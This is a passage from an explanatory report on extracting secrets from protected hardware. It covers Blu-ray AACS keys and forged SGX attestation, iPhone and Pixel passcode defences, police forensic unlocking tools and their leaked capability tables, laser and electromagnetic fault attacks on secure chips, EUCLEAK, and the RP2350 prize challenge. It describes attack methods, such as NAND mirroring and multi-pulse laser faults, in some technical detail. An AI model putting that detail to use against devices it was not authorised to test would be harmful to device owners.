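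As with any class break, though, an attacker with a repeatable method could buy another player of the same model when AACS LA revoked the first. AACS LA would then have to either let the attacker keep extracting keys or disable every unit of the model, including those of honest customers. Keys did eventually leak from hardware. In *Full AACSess*, a talk at the Chaos Computer Club's congress, Batori lists the PlayStation 3's firmware among the places where people regularly found new keys.

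### Ultra HD discs and Intel's enclave

In 2015 AACS LA introduced a second version, AACS2, for Ultra HD Blu-ray. This time it kept the specification secret. The only licensed PC player was CyberLink's PowerDVD, which needed an Intel processor with SGX (Software Guard Extensions), a trusted execution environment whose protected regions are called enclaves.

PowerDVD shipped without AACS2 keys and downloaded them from CyberLink after the PC proved that CyberLink's program was running inside a genuine enclave. It proved this by attestation, in which Intel's software signs a description of the program with a key held in the processor's protected memory.

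Van Schaik and colleagues forged the proof that a program was running inside SGX. They used a published attack called Foreshadow to extract the attestation key from an unpatched laptop processor. They then ran CyberLink's download program outside SGX and used the key to sign a false statement that it was running inside. The server accepted the statement and sent them working device keys, along with the certificates that a disc drive requires. They added the keys to VLC, a free video player, and played an unmodified Ultra HD disc on a Linux PC without SGX. The attack did not require opening a chip or fitting hardware like the memory interposers that others later used on servers.

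Intel had already issued a fix for Foreshadow, but CyberLink's server accepted machines that lacked it. The fix reached customers through an update to the PC's BIOS, its built-in start-up software. Van Schaik and colleagues examined six manufacturers' updates for six SGX flaws and found that the typical manufacturer took 52 days to cover half its products. Owners then had to install the update themselves, and many people who only want to watch a film never would. CyberLink could have refused to serve machines without the fix, but it would have lost much of its market. The researchers recommended giving each small group of customers its own keys, so that revoking one group's keys would affect few people.

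AACS LA does use the tree. Van Schaik and colleagues compared the headers of published discs and found that one series of updates had excluded 45 software players and a later one had excluded a block of 1,000.

Licensed playback on PCs has since ended. What Hi-Fi?'s *Intel discontinues support for UHD Blu-ray discs in its newest PC chips* reported that Intel left SGX out of its 11th- and 12th-generation desktop and laptop chips. CyberLink states that Ultra HD discs have not been playable on Windows PCs since April 2025. Copying continues, and DVDFab (2026) was still adding features to its commercial copying tools in May 2026. Fewer companies now make stand-alone players. Mediasat's *Sony winds down sales of its last UHD Blu-ray player* (2026) reported in November that Sony's last model was out of stock in several countries, while Panasonic still sold its own.

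### Discs already sold

AACS LA can change the header only on discs not yet pressed. Existing discs still carry a copy of the media key that the revoked player can decrypt, so the player's leaked keys will open those discs for as long as they last. Replacing pay-TV cards also protected only future broadcasts, but that mattered less to broadcasters, who mostly sell tonight's programmes, than it does to studios, which hope to sell the same film for years.

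The AACS licensing authority sometimes has a reason not to revoke a key. A CITP Blog post describes a hypothetical attacker who keeps one player's device keys secret and posts title keys for a few films each week. If the authority blacklists the player, the attacker no longer has a reason to keep the device keys secret and may publish them, which would open every earlier disc. If it does nothing, most of those discs stay secure but new films continue to leak. The attacker can therefore release title keys just slowly enough to avoid being blacklisted. A reader replied that studios make most of their money in the first weeks after release, so the authority would probably blacklist the player even if that exposed the old discs.

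Van Schaik and colleagues found the same limit in Secret, a blockchain that uses SGX to keep transactions private. Every computer in the network held the same 32-byte seed in an enclave, and they extracted it from one server they had bought. Secret's developers then switched to a new seed, which protected later transactions. But earlier transactions were already on a public ledger, and anyone who had copied the old seed could still decrypt them.

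## Smartphones, secure elements and the police forensics trade

An AACS player has to contain everything it needs to decrypt a film, because it must work for anyone who uses it. A locked phone can leave out the passcode, which is needed to decrypt its data and which only its user knows. Phones also face different attackers, mostly police officers with a seized phone or companies that sell them unlocking tools, and these attackers want the data on one particular device.

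### A passcode tied to one chip

An iPhone encrypts its files with keys that depend on both the passcode and the unique ID (UID), a per-device key in the processor's fuses. Since the A9 chip, the Secure Enclave has generated the UID during manufacture, and according to Apple, neither the company nor its suppliers have a copy. Software can use the UID but can't read it, so someone who copies the encrypted files to a fast computer can't test passcodes there and has to make every guess on the phone.

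Each guess is also deliberately slow. Apple's *Passcodes and passwords* explains that the phone repeats a calculation until one attempt takes about 80 milliseconds. Trying every six-digit code would take

1,000,000 × 0.08 seconds = 80,000 seconds ≈ 22 hours

and an attacker would need half that on average. All the four-digit codes would take about 13 minutes. Six characters drawn from lowercase letters and digits would take more than five and a half years, so a user with a good enough passcode hardly needs any other protection against guessing.

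The limit on wrong guesses protects a six-digit code more than the slow calculation does, which alone would delay the police by less than a day. After the fourth wrong code, the iPhone imposes a wait of 1 minute, followed by waits of 5 minutes, 15 minutes, 1 hour, 3 hours and 8 hours after further wrong codes. The tenth wrong code disables the phone. The waits total 12 hours and 21 minutes, enough time for the chip to try about 556,000 codes if there were no limit. Ten guesses have a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a randomly chosen six-digit code, but the attacker's odds are much better when the owner has used a birthday.

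Apple now limits passcode guesses strictly, but in the early days of iOS they were practically unlimited, according to *The Evolution of iOS Passcode Security* (Afonin, 2025), a post on the blog of a company that makes forensic tools.

An attacker who can reset the count can ignore the limit, so it matters where the phone keeps it. In iPhones first released since autumn 2020, the count is in a separate storage chip, in what Apple calls a counter lockbox. An unlocking attempt works like this:

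1. The Secure Enclave combines the passcode with the UID and sends the result to the storage chip over an encrypted connection.
2. The storage chip adds one to its counter. If the new count is over the limit, it erases the lockbox.
3. Otherwise it combines what it received with its own secret key and a random number, and compares the result with a stored value.
4. If they match, it sets the counter back to zero and returns a secret that the enclave needs to unlock the user's files.

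The chip counts each attempt before checking it, so an attacker can't avoid using up a guess by cutting the power after a wrong answer. Replacing the storage chip with a new one doesn't help either, because the secret is removed along with the old chip.

An attacker could try to extract the UID and then guess the passcode on other hardware. A thousand processors, each as fast as the phone's, would try every six-digit code in 80 seconds, although on newer phones the attacker would also need the storage chip's secrets. Alternatively, the attacker could leave the keys in the phone, defeat the limit on guesses and make the phone test the codes. A third approach is to copy the data while the phone is using the keys, which doesn't require the passcode.

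### Before and after the first unlock

Whether the third approach works depends largely on whether anyone has unlocked the phone since it last started. Until someone does, a state forensic companies call "before first unlock" (BFU), the phone can't calculate the keys to most of the user's files. After the first unlock (AFU), it keeps many keys available even when the screen is locked, so that apps can keep working. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the operating system can then read the files. According to a contributor to the forum discussion *Updated Cellebrite iPhone Support Matrix Leak*, an attack in this state gets nearly all the data.

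The police therefore want to keep a seized phone from restarting. In 2024 Apple began making iPhones restart automatically if nobody had unlocked them for 72 hours. Magnet Forensics, which makes the Graykey unlocking tool, had a way around this by early 2025, according to a training video from that time described in TechRadar's *Report claims cops have breached one of iOS’s most secure features*. The public learned of it only in autumn 2026. Engadget's *Police may have new ways to access data on locked iPhones* quotes a Magnet employee saying that even if the phone restarts, "the AFU state is not lost". This is surprising, because a restart should clear the keys from working memory. The tool may save something that lets the phone recover them, or it may prevent a full restart. Magnet has not publicly explained the method.

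### The San Bernardino iPhone

In December 2015 the FBI recovered an iPhone 5c from a terrorist suspect in San Bernardino, California. Neither the FBI nor the National Security Agency could unlock it. The FBI then asked Apple for a version of iOS without some of its security features. Apple refused, and a magistrate judge ordered it to comply. Less than 24 hours before a hearing on the order, the Justice Department asked for a delay, and later in March 2016 it dropped the case because it had got into the phone without Apple's help.

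The iPhone 5c was one of the last models without a Secure Enclave, and it recorded wrong passcode guesses in its ordinary flash memory. Outside experts suggested copying that memory, guessing until the phone imposed a delay, and then restoring the copy. The FBI's director, James Comey, told reporters that this method didn't work.

Sergei Skorobogatov, the Cambridge researcher who had read keys from the light of switching transistors, showed that it did. *The bumpy road towards iPhone 5c NAND mirroring* (Skorobogatov, 2016) describes how he used second-hand phones from eBay, only two of them fully working, and parts costing under $100. Apple had glued the flash chip to the board with epoxy, so he weakened the glue with a hot wire, heated the chip to over 300 °C and lifted it off with a thin blade. He wired it back to the board through a connector, but the longer wires distorted the signals,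 and the phone kept crashing until he added small resistors. He then recorded the traffic between the phone and the chip to learn Apple's undocumented commands.

Each cycle gave him six guesses before the phone imposed a one-minute wait. Restoring the memory and restarting took about 90 seconds a cycle, so trying all the four-digit codes would take

10,000 / 6 × 90 seconds = 150,000 seconds

or roughly 40 hours. At first, a copy on another flash chip would not start the phone. Skorobogatov found that the phone also read hidden pages, and that some of its slow set-up commands contained very short bursts of fast data. Once he had copied the hidden pages too, the duplicate worked. An attacker could then restore one chip while using another, which would cut the cycle to 45 seconds and the search to about 20 hours. Six-digit codes would take about three months.

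These times are calculations, because Skorobogatov demonstrated the reset but did not run a complete search. He also had spare phones to practise on, while the FBI needed to unlock one particular phone, and he warned that removing the chip could damage it. But he worked alone on a small budget, and his success disproves Comey's claim that the method could not work.

He never learned the UID and didn't need to, because the phone tested the codes for him. He recommended that phones authenticate the memory chip and reject old data restored to it. Apple's later lockbox has both protections. Even the iPhone 6 had a separate memory chip for the enclave, so copying the main flash memory would probably not have been enough on that model.

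### checkm8, usbliter8 and what they left protected

In 2019 a hacker published checkm8, an attack on the boot ROM of Apple's A5 to A11 chips. It worked on every iPhone from the 4S, released eight years earlier, to the X, released about two years earlier. Apple could not fix the flaw in phones it had already sold. The attack requires a cable and a phone in DFU mode, a recovery state meant for reinstalling the system. According to Security Affairs' *usbliter8 Brings Unpatchable BootROM Exploit to Apple A12 and A13 Devices*, checkm8 enabled years of jailbreaking and forensic work.

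checkm8 lets someone run any program on the main processor, but only after restarting the phone, which returns it to the BFU state, where most files are unreadable without the passcode. From the A10 onwards, Apple also made the enclave's encryption circuit calculate different keys when the phone starts in DFU mode, so that software started this way can't get at passcode-protected data. checkm8 therefore gave investigators the files that an iPhone leaves available before the first unlock, and the rest only if they knew the passcode or had a separate attack on the enclave.

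The next two generations of chip appeared safe until June 2026. *Introducing usbliter8* (2026), by the security company Paradigm Shift, describes an unpatchable flaw in the A12 and A13, which Apple used in the iPhone XS and iPhone 11 families. The first of these phones had gone on sale almost eight years earlier. When a computer sends USB data to a phone that is starting up, the phone's USB controller stores the data in memory and moves a pointer to the next free location. A series of unusually short packets makes the pointer move backwards instead, so the controller writes data where it shouldn't.

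According to MacRumors' *Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Facing New Unpatchable Exploit* (2026), the exploit does not work on the A11, because its software resets the pointer after each packet, or on the A14, because its boot ROM correctly sets up a circuit that restricts where the controller can write. The A13 was harder to exploit than the A12 because it checks return addresses for tampering, but the researchers found a way around the check. They did not break the Secure Enclave, though they warned that control of the boot ROM makes the enclave easier to attack.

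### Attacks on the secure elements

Researchers have also attacked the enclave directly. In 2017 a hacker called xerub published the key that decrypts the enclave's software on the iPhone 5s. The key let people study the software for errors, but it did not unlock anyone's files. In 2020 Pangu, a Chinese hacking team, announced a flaw in the enclave's own boot ROM on some of the older chips that checkm8 also affects.

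An attacker who controls the enclave's software may be able to skip the waits between guesses, but still can't read the UID, which stays inside the encryption circuit. Yifan Lu extracted the PlayStation Vita's keys from a similar circuit by glitching it. Apple's defences against this kind of attack include monitors that stop the enclave's clocks if the voltage or frequency leaves its normal range and, since the A9, protection against measuring the circuit's power use. Nobody appears to have published an extraction of a UID from a chip with these defences.

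Google's equivalent is the Titan M, a separate security chip it introduced with the Pixel 3 in 2018. It holds a secret that the phone needs to decrypt its files, releases it only for the correct passcode, and makes the user wait after wrong ones. In 2022 Damiano Melotti and Maxime Rossi Bellom, of the French company Quarkslab, found that a malformed command could write a single byte to the wrong place in the chip's memory. They used this to run their own code on the chip and extract keys it protected for apps. To send the command, an attacker needed full control of Android or wires soldered to the chip's connections. Google fixed the error with an update. The Pixel 6 and later phones have a successor, the Titan M2.

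### What the forensic companies offer

Most buyers of phone attacks buy a finished tool from a company such as Magnet or its Israeli competitor Cellebrite and never see research like this. *Demystifying phone unlocking tools* (2026), an overview by the Italian digital-rights group Osservatorio Nessuno, finds that these tools exploit the same kinds of flaw that researchers present at conferences. The companies specialise in collecting such attacks systematically for many phones and turning them into a product.

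Phone forensics companies give customers tables of the phones they can open, and several of these tables have leaked. Cellebrite's tables from April 2024 showed no access to locked iPhones running iOS 17.4, according to *Leaked Docs Show What Phones Cellebrite Can (and Can’t) Unlock*, an article by the news site 404 Media. Graykey's tables leaked that November. 404 Media's *Leaked Documents Show What Phones Secretive Tech ‘Graykey’ Can Unlock* reported partial access to modern iPhones on iOS 18 and 18.0.1, and 9to5Mac added that Graykey had full access to the iPhone 11.

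404 Media's *Someone Snuck Into a Cellebrite Microsoft Teams Call* describes how, in October 2025, someone joined a Cellebrite video call and published a picture of the company's table showing which Google Pixels it could hack. Briefly's *Leaker reveals which Pixels are vulnerable to Cellebrite phone hacking* summarises the results, which differed sharply between phones running Google's own software and those running GrapheneOS, a version of Android with extra security.

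A newer leak, from October 2026, concerns a Cellebrite product called Advanced Unlocks. Schneier (2026), in *Possible new Cellebrite iPhone Radio Zero-Day*, quotes the company's description of it as an attack on phones in the AFU state, using a device with a range of about 8 metres. A radio attack would avoid Apple's restrictions on the USB port. One reader wrote that Apple had already fixed the flaw, but gave no evidence.

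The companies' public announcements are vaguer. In March 2026 Cellebrite (2026) claimed support for the iPhone 17 and iOS 26. In December Passware (2026) announced that its software could decrypt Samsung's Galaxy S22 series. The last column below shows the time from the release of the phone or software to the date of the document, or to the date of the news report if the document's date is unknown.

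| Document | Phones and software | Phone state | Claimed result | Time since release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cellebrite table, April 2024 | iPhones on iOS 17.4 | Locked | No access | 4 to 8 weeks |
| Graykey table, reported November 2024 | iPhone 11 on iOS 18 and 18.0.1 | Not reported | Full | iOS 18: 9 weeks |
| Same | iPhone 12 to 16 on iOS 18 and 18.0.1 | Not reported | Partial | iOS 18: 9 weeks |
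| Cellebrite table, October 2025 | Pixel 6 to 9 on Google's software | BFU, AFU and unlocked | Data, but no passcode guessing | Pixel 9: 14 months |
| Same | Pixels on GrapheneOS | BFU and AFU | Access only to versions from before late 2022 | Nearly 3 years without access to newer versions |
| Cellebrite announcement, March 2026 | iPhone 17, iOS 26 | Not stated | "Support" | 6 months |
| Cellebrite leak, October 2026 | iPhones, versions not reported | AFU | Access by radio | Not reported |
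| Passware announcement, December 2026 | Galaxy S22 series | Not stated | Decryption | 57 months |

For the phones that a tool could open, most of these times are upper limits, because the tool's maker may have had the attack for months before the document's date. Graykey's table shows that Magnet needed no more than about nine weeks to get some data from phones on iOS 18, but not that this is typical. A contributor to the discussion of Cellebrite's updated iPhone table thought the company was usually a few months behind Apple.

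### How far to trust the tables

Leaked tables are better evidence than advertisements because they include the devices a tool cannot open. In a video, Cellebrite claimed that its premium service could obtain the passcode for "nearly all of today's mobile devices", including those with the latest software, but its leaked table listed current iPhones that the company could not open. Cellebrite also had a reason to make the table accurate, since a police laboratory would soon find out if the tool did not work.

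But key terms are undefined. "Partial" access might mean most of a user's messages or only a list of file names. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *New leaks on police phone unlocking tech* notes that the Graykey documents do not define the term, and that earlier reporting suggests it may cover information about files without their contents. "Support" for the iPhone 17 could mean only that the tool can copy data from a phone its user has already unlocked. The tables also give no success rates, so an attack that works on one phone in five may look the same as one that always works.

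They don't describe methods either, so one of their clearest patterns is hard to interpret. Graykey had full access to the iPhone 11 but only partial access to the iPhone 12 and later. The forum discussion of Cellebrite's tables puts the limit of Cellebrite's passcode guessing at the same point and attributes it to better secure elements. That is plausible, because the iPhone 12 was among the first phones with the counter lockbox. But it was also the first iPhone with the A14 chip, which is immune to usbliter8. Magnet and Cellebrite may have known about that flaw, or a similar one, years before Paradigm Shift published it. Either change, or both together, could explain the limit.

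Speculation on another forum fits the idea that the companies can get round the waits on some phones. In *Claims made by forensics companies, their capabilities, and how GrapheneOS fares*, a contributor suggested that Cellebrite's marketing term "Supersonic" means about 12 passcode guesses a second. That is close to the 12.5 a second that a phone could make at 80 milliseconds per guess. If the contributor is right, Cellebrite had removed the waits on those phones but still had to use the phone's own chip, and a six-digit code would take up to about a day.

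Forensics companies keep some attacks out of the products they sell. An updated iPhone table from 2024 marked some entries "available in CAS", which the forum thread *Cellebrite Premium July 2024 documentation* describes as a service where police send the phone to Cellebrite. The company can then use an attack without giving customers a copy that might leak or reveal the flaw to Apple. Intelligence agencies may have further methods that police cannot buy. "No access" in a leaked table therefore means only that one company did not offer that attack in that product on that date. Magnet's way round the automatic restart was not publicly known for more than a year and a half, even though the company was training police to use it.

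The companies have less control over who uses the tools they do ship. Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group, found evidence that Russia had used Cellebrite's extraction tool on opposition politician Andrey Pivovarov's iPhone months after the company said it had cut ties with the country (Stanciuc, 2026, *Russia cracked an activist’s iPhone with Cellebrite*). A state can therefore use an attack it could not develop itself, even when the seller no longer wants it to.

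### Phones with no public extraction

Nobody appears to have published a boot ROM attack, a way past the counter lockbox or a method of reading the UID for the iPhone 12 and later. Nor does anyone appear to have published a way past the passcode protection in the Pixel 6 and later. Cellebrite's table from October 2025 shows that the company could not guess passcodes on the Pixel 6 to 9 with its ordinary product. The table did not include the Pixel 10, which was only a few months old. The oldest of these phones have now held out for five to six years against well-funded companies trying to open them, which the Xbox One did not face.

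That record covers the keys and the passcode, not all the data. The same table lists data as extractable from those Pixels in every state when they run Google's software, and the attacks on iPhones in the AFU state bypass the secure element. A phone with a hard-to-guess passcode is much better protected if it is seized switched off than if it is seized running. A user can switch a phone off, but a device that has to work unattended must keep its keys available all the time.

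## Laboratory attacks and prize challenges on secure chips

Researchers who attack a chip in a laboratory often report how long the work took, how many chips they ruined, what equipment they used and what secret they obtained. Cellebrite's leaked tables list the phones the company could open, but omit the time taken and the number of phones ruined.

### A three-class scale and a $300 attack

IBM's 1991 scale ranks attackers from class I (clever outsiders) to class III (funded organisations). Class I attackers tend to exploit existing weaknesses rather than create new ones, while class III attackers can analyse a whole system in depth.

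A European signals agency once described the DS5000 family, which includes the DS5002, as the most secure processors on general sale. According to Anderson and Kuhn's *Tamper Resistance*, Kuhn broke the DS5002 in a student laboratory in under three months, using a circuit that cost less than $100 and a test clip that cost about $200. He could try more than 300 encrypted instructions a second, so his first search, through every combination of two bytes, took at most

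65,536 / 300 ≈ 218 seconds

The next search typically needed fewer than 2,500 attempts, or about eight seconds. Kuhn also broke a code lock that Germany's information security agency had set as a challenge. The chip's maker sold a version with a metal layer to keep out probing needles, but Kuhn didn't use needles. He was a student, and he and Anderson put him in class I, although the chip had defences against well-equipped laboratories.

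Advanced equipment was also becoming cheaper. In 1996 Anderson and Kuhn put the price of a focused ion beam workstation at several million dollars. Three years later Kömmerling and Kuhn put it at under half a million and counted more than a hundred organisations that had one. They saw no really effective short-term protection for smartcards against a carefully planned attack with such a machine. Some defences were also carelessly designed. The designers of one chip had extended its data wires several micrometres beyond the edge of its protective wire mesh. In other products a broken mesh only set a warning flag, and the designers relied on software that the attacker had already disabled to erase the keys.

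These results are dated. Smartcards in 1999 had features of 500 to 1,000 nanometres, about 18 to 36 times as large as those in the Xbox One's main chip.

### Tarnovsky's route through the mesh

In February 2010 Christopher Tarnovsky, who had worked for the pay-TV company NDS, presented an attack on Infineon's SLE 66PE chips. Some of these chips were Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs), which store encryption keys in PCs, and others controlled licensing in products such as the Xbox 360.

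Tarnovsky (2010), in *Deconstructing a 'Secure' Processor*, presents his attack as a general procedure ending in "Mission accomplished, next chip!" He bought chips for pennies apiece, dissolved the packages in acid and stripped the silicon layer by layer. He overlaid photographs of the layers in Photoshop to plan a route through an intact chip. A break in the protective wire mesh would have disabled the chip, so he used a focused ion beam to bridge some of the mesh's wires before cutting holes three micrometres wide. He lowered needles through the holes onto the data wires in the processor's core, where the instructions travel unencrypted.

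Accounts of the time he needed differ. CBS News' *PC Security Chip Hacked* gives six months, while Wilson (2010), in *Researcher Cracks Security Of Widely Used Computer Chip*, gives about nine and mentions that he went through many chips and needles. Redmondmag's *Black Hat* (2010) puts the commercial cost of the reverse engineering at about $200,000, but reports that Tarnovsky could now open another chip in six or seven hours. Wilson gives the price of electron microscope time as $350 an hour. If he needed the microscope for all seven hours, that would cost

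7 × $350 = $2,450

or a little over 1 per cent of the cost of the first break.

Tarnovsky said he could read all the keys on the chip. He had extracted almost all of its code, though he still had questions about how it worked. He said Infineon first told him the attack was impossible, but the company told CBS News it had known about this type of attack when it tested the chips. It considered the risk manageable because the attacker gets into only one computer. That argument is reasonable for a PC with its own keys, but weaker for satellite receivers and game accessories, where Tarnovsky thought the attack could help pirates.

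### Lasers against small secure memories

Ledger makes hardware wallets, small devices that hold the secret "seed" used to derive an owner's cryptocurrency keys. Its laboratory, the Donjon, has repeatedly attacked chips in the Coldcard, a competing wallet made by Coinkite.

The Donjon began in early 2019 with the ATECC508A, a cheap memory chip for storing secrets. *Black-box Laser Fault Injection on a Secure Memory* (Hériveaux, 2020) lists the chip's voltage sensors, metal shield and internal clock, but no defence against lasers. According to Coinkite, the attackers had to destroy the wallet's welded case, unsolder the chip, remove its plastic and grind down the silicon before aiming a laser at the back. A single pulse at the right moment let them read a secret the chip was supposed to withhold.

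The next version, the ATECC608A, ran two security checks during the read command. Hériveaux (2021), in *Defeating a Secure Element with Multiple Laser Fault Injections*, got past both with two laser pulses. He had no design documents and settled on two pulses after trying one, two and four. The maker, Microchip, then released the ATECC608B. Hériveaux (2022), in *Triple Exploit Chain with Laser Fault Injection on a Secure Element*, found that it had the same silicon with new code in its read-only memory, and reported three more vulnerabilities. Microchip had added checks to the code but had not changed the circuit that supplied their data, so a laser could still turn bytes read from the chip's storage into all zeros or all ones.

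A failed pulse can destroy the chip. Tangem's *Laser Fault Injection (LFI) Attacks Against Secure Elements* reports that the Donjon lost a significant number of ATECC chips while looking for the right settings. Tangem is a competitor whose own product the Donjon has attacked, but such losses are common in this work. They matter little during practice, when any chip will do, but a thief with one stolen wallet can't replace the chip that holds the seed.

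Coinkite's newer Mk4 wallet takes advantage of this. In 2023 Abdellatif and Hériveaux (2023) reported that one of its chips, the DS28C36, resisted single pulses, but they defeated it with two. Coinkite's *Donjon Faults SE2 on Mk4* replied that the seed was still safe because an attacker would have to break three chips from different makers. If an attacker has, say, an 80 per cent chance of opening each chip without destroying it, the chance of succeeding with all three is

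0.8³ ≈ 51 per cent

The attacker would also have to develop three different attacks. Coinkite has an obvious interest in this argument, but the arithmetic is sound unless one shortcut works on all three chips.

### EUCLEAK and fourteen years of certificates

Anyone could easily buy and study the ATECC chips, but makers of more expensive secure elements restrict access to their chips and pay accredited laboratories to test them. In 2024, NinjaLab, a French security company, published an attack on one such family of Infineon chips. Its researcher Thomas Roche demonstrated it on a YubiKey 5Ci, a small device that proves its owner's identity to websites.

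Roche first studied the Feitian A22, a programmable smartcard with a similar chip, to learn how Infineon's software calculated ECDSA signatures. Each signature involves dividing by a random number, *m*, and anyone who learns *m* can calculate the private key, as fail0verflow did with Sony's. To divide by *m*, the chip calculates its inverse with the extended Euclidean algorithm. The timing of the steps depends on the number being inverted, and a probe near the chip can measure that timing from the chip's electromagnetic radiation.

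Infineon had tried to hide *m* by first multiplying it by a random 32-bit number, *t*. Roche shows in *EUCLEAK* that the timing reveals the product, *b* = *tm*. An attacker can then divide *b* by every possible value of *t* to get candidates for *m*, and check the private key each one gives against the device's public key. There are only 2³², or about 4.3 billion, values to try.

The attacker needs the device for a few minutes to take measurements, along with expensive equipment and custom software. A copied key lets them clone the YubiKey, though they may also need the owner's password or PIN. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how the security company NCC Group reproduced the attack after a request in late 2024. YubiKeys with firmware 5.7, released in May 2024, use different signing software and are not known to be vulnerable.

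The flaw had survived about 80 evaluations at the highest level of Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products. For smartcard chips, evaluators give each successful attack points for time, expertise, knowledge of the design, samples and equipment. They score it twice, once for finding the attack and once for repeating it on another unit. A chip passes at the highest level only if every attack they find scores at least 31. An illustrative, unofficial score for EUCLEAK might be:

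| Factor | Assumption | Finding it | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Over a month to find, under a day to repeat | 5 | 3 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | 4 |
| Knowledge of the design | Public | 0 | 0 |
| Samples | Fewer than ten | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 3 | 4 |
| Total | | 13 | 11 |

The total is 24, well short of 31. Allowing for more than a hundred practice chips would add only three points. An evaluator who had found the attack and scored it this way would have had to fail the chip.

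The high rating therefore predicted that the attacks evaluators knew about would be expensive, but not that a cheaper one didn't exist. The number of evaluations added less assurance than it seems to. If each had independently had a 5 per cent chance of finding the flaw, the chance of all 80 missing it would have been

0.95⁸⁰ ≈ 1.7 per cent

More likely, the evaluators kept looking in the same places, or each had a much smaller chance of finding it.

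Fourteen years without a public break is still a long time. But few outsiders could study Infineon's software, and Roche made progress only after finding a programmable card that used it. As with the consoles that hackers ignored, it is hard to tell how much good engineering contributed to the chip's record.

### The RP2350 challenge

Raspberry Pi published the boot ROM code for the RP2350, a microcontroller it released in August 2024, and offered $10,000 to the first person to extract a 128-bit secret from the chip's one-time-programmable memory. Signed start-up code and a read lock protected the secret, and the chip had glitch detectors. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) notes that a special test board gave competitors easier access to the power and clock lines.

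Nobody had won after a month. In September the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to 31 December. It also hired Hextree, a security training company, to attack the chip outside the competition. Aedan Cullen presented a successful attack at the Chaos Computer Club's congress on 27 December, between four and five months after the start. In January 2025 Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* announced four valid entries, and each winner received the full $20,000. With Hextree's attack, there were five:

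| Attacker | Method | Corrected in later chips |
|---|---|---|
| Aedan Cullen | Voltage glitch on the one-time memory's supply | Yes |
| Marius Muench | Fault that skips one instruction during a restart | Yes |
| Kévin Courdesses | Laser pulse | Yes |
| IOActive | Imaging the memory cells with a focused ion beam | No |
| Hextree | Two electromagnetic pulses | Yes |

Cullen exploited the memory's behaviour during a power fault. According to Raspberry Pi, quoted in the hobbyist forum thread *Security through transparency*, the memory could return the last value it had read instead of the correct one. A wrong value in the security settings re-enabled debugging, which gave access to the secret. Muench's attack relied on the order in which a compiler had arranged some instructions. Skipping either of two of them made the chip restart in a mode it should have blocked. The glitch detectors missed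 Hextree's pulses because they measure conditions only at certain places on the chip, and an electromagnetic pulse can disturb a small area elsewhere (Muench, 2025).

Raspberry Pi's challenge is closer to an experiment than the history of any game console. The secret, the reward and the starting date were the same for everyone, and there is a record that nobody succeeded in the first month. But Raspberry Pi extended the deadline and doubled the prize at the same time, so it is unclear which helped more. There is also no count of the people who tried and failed, or of the hours they spent.

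The variety of the attacks also suggests that the chip had more flaws than were found. If five teams each independently find one of *n* equally easy-to-find flaws, the chance that all five find different ones is 4 per cent for *n* = 5, 30 per cent for *n* = 10 and 58 per cent for *n* = 20. These assumptions favour the conclusion that there were more flaws, since a team with a laser will naturally look for flaws that a laser can exploit, but the result is still a reason not to assume that four corrections made the chip secure.

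According to *Security through transparency* (Pluimers, 2025), Raspberry Pi soon announced another challenge, to defeat an AES implementation designed to resist power analysis. The result would not measure how well the corrected RP2350 withstands glitches, because the challenge tests a different defence.

### From a workbench to a hostile owner

Makers often reply that laboratory attacks are unrealistic. The Trusted Computing Group, which sets the standards for TPMs, told CBS News that Tarnovsky's attack would be "exceedingly difficult to replicate in a real-world environment". Nilov argues similarly in *Our Response to Ledger Donjon's Latest Report* that attacking Tangem's wallet cards requires the card itself, a laser and expert skills. These are good reasons for an ordinary customer not to worry much about a lost wallet, but they offer little reassurance when the attacker owns the device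 and can pay for a laboratory, as a state can.

A published attack shows that a particular team could extract a particular secret with the resources it had. It does not show that anyone has used the method to steal something. The attack's cost is only an upper limit on the cost of extracting the secret, because a better-informed attacker might spend less. Hériveaux, for example, worked without design documents, which a state might obtain from a maker or steal.

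Laboratories also have advantages that a hostile attacker may lack. They can destroy practice chips and need not hide their work or return the device in working order. Ledger Donjon began testing TROPIC01, an openly documented secure element, on samples from the maker with the laser sensors disabled, according to its *Laser Fault Injection on the TROPIC01 Open-Source Secure Element*. Results from such samples help find weak spots but don't show that an attack would work with the sensors on.

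Evidence of whether people use these methods outside research has to come from other records. The pay-TV court cases are some of the best, because NDS's engineers testified that they opened competitors' cards as part of their work.

### Modules that erase their keys

Most of the chips in these studies had no power source of their own, so attackers could work on them while they were switched off. Larger security modules carry a battery, so they can respond to tampering at any time by erasing their secrets. Kömmerling and Kuhn, who were pessimistic about smartcards, called erasure highly effective in modules such as the IBM 4758, a cryptographic processor that banks installed in their servers.

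An earlier IBM design, µABYSS, used four layers of wire 80 micrometres thick, wrapped around the circuit and embedded in hard epoxy, to detect intruders. Acids that dissolve epoxy conduct electricity, so they would probably short-circuit the wires and trigger the alarm. *Tamper Resistance* suggests that an attacker might have to short out the winding by hand, guided by X-rays and voltage measurements. Even after the power is cut, memory keeps its contents for seconds at room temperature, and for minutes or hours if the attacker cools the circuit with liquid nitrogen.

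The known extraction of keys from a 4758 avoided these defences by using the module's ordinary software interface, so the sensors had nothing to detect. In 2001 two Cambridge researchers, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton, combined permitted commands in a way the designers had not foreseen, and the module exported its keys in a form the researchers could decrypt. Nobody appears to have published a physical extraction from a 4758, but few people could afford to destroy several modules while learning how.

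Anderson and Kuhn found stronger protection in nuclear weapons, where some control devices destroy themselves with explosives if tampered with. After tests showed that chip fragments a millimetre across could survive the blast, engineers split each key into two parts and stored them more than a millimetre apart. Treaty verification only required that tampering be detected, so engineers put seismic sensors in steel tubes, set them in concrete underground and relied on surprise inspections as a further check. Anderson and Kuhn recommended both explosives and guards for anyone who needed to be nearly certain of protecting a key from a funded organisation. A senior official at a military agency who read a draft agreed that chips could not keep their contents from a capable, motivated opponent, and said that a designer could at most "impose cost and delay".

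## What states have done with devices in their hands

Intelligence agencies can afford every attack in the laboratory studies, but they do not publish their results. Much of the public evidence about their work on protected hardware comes from secret papers that Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave to journalists in 2013. These include conference abstracts, budget pages and a damage review. They were written for colleagues, so they are probably more candid than a press release, but speakers who want an audience and managers defending a budget can exaggerate too.

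### Sandia's attempts on Apple's shared key

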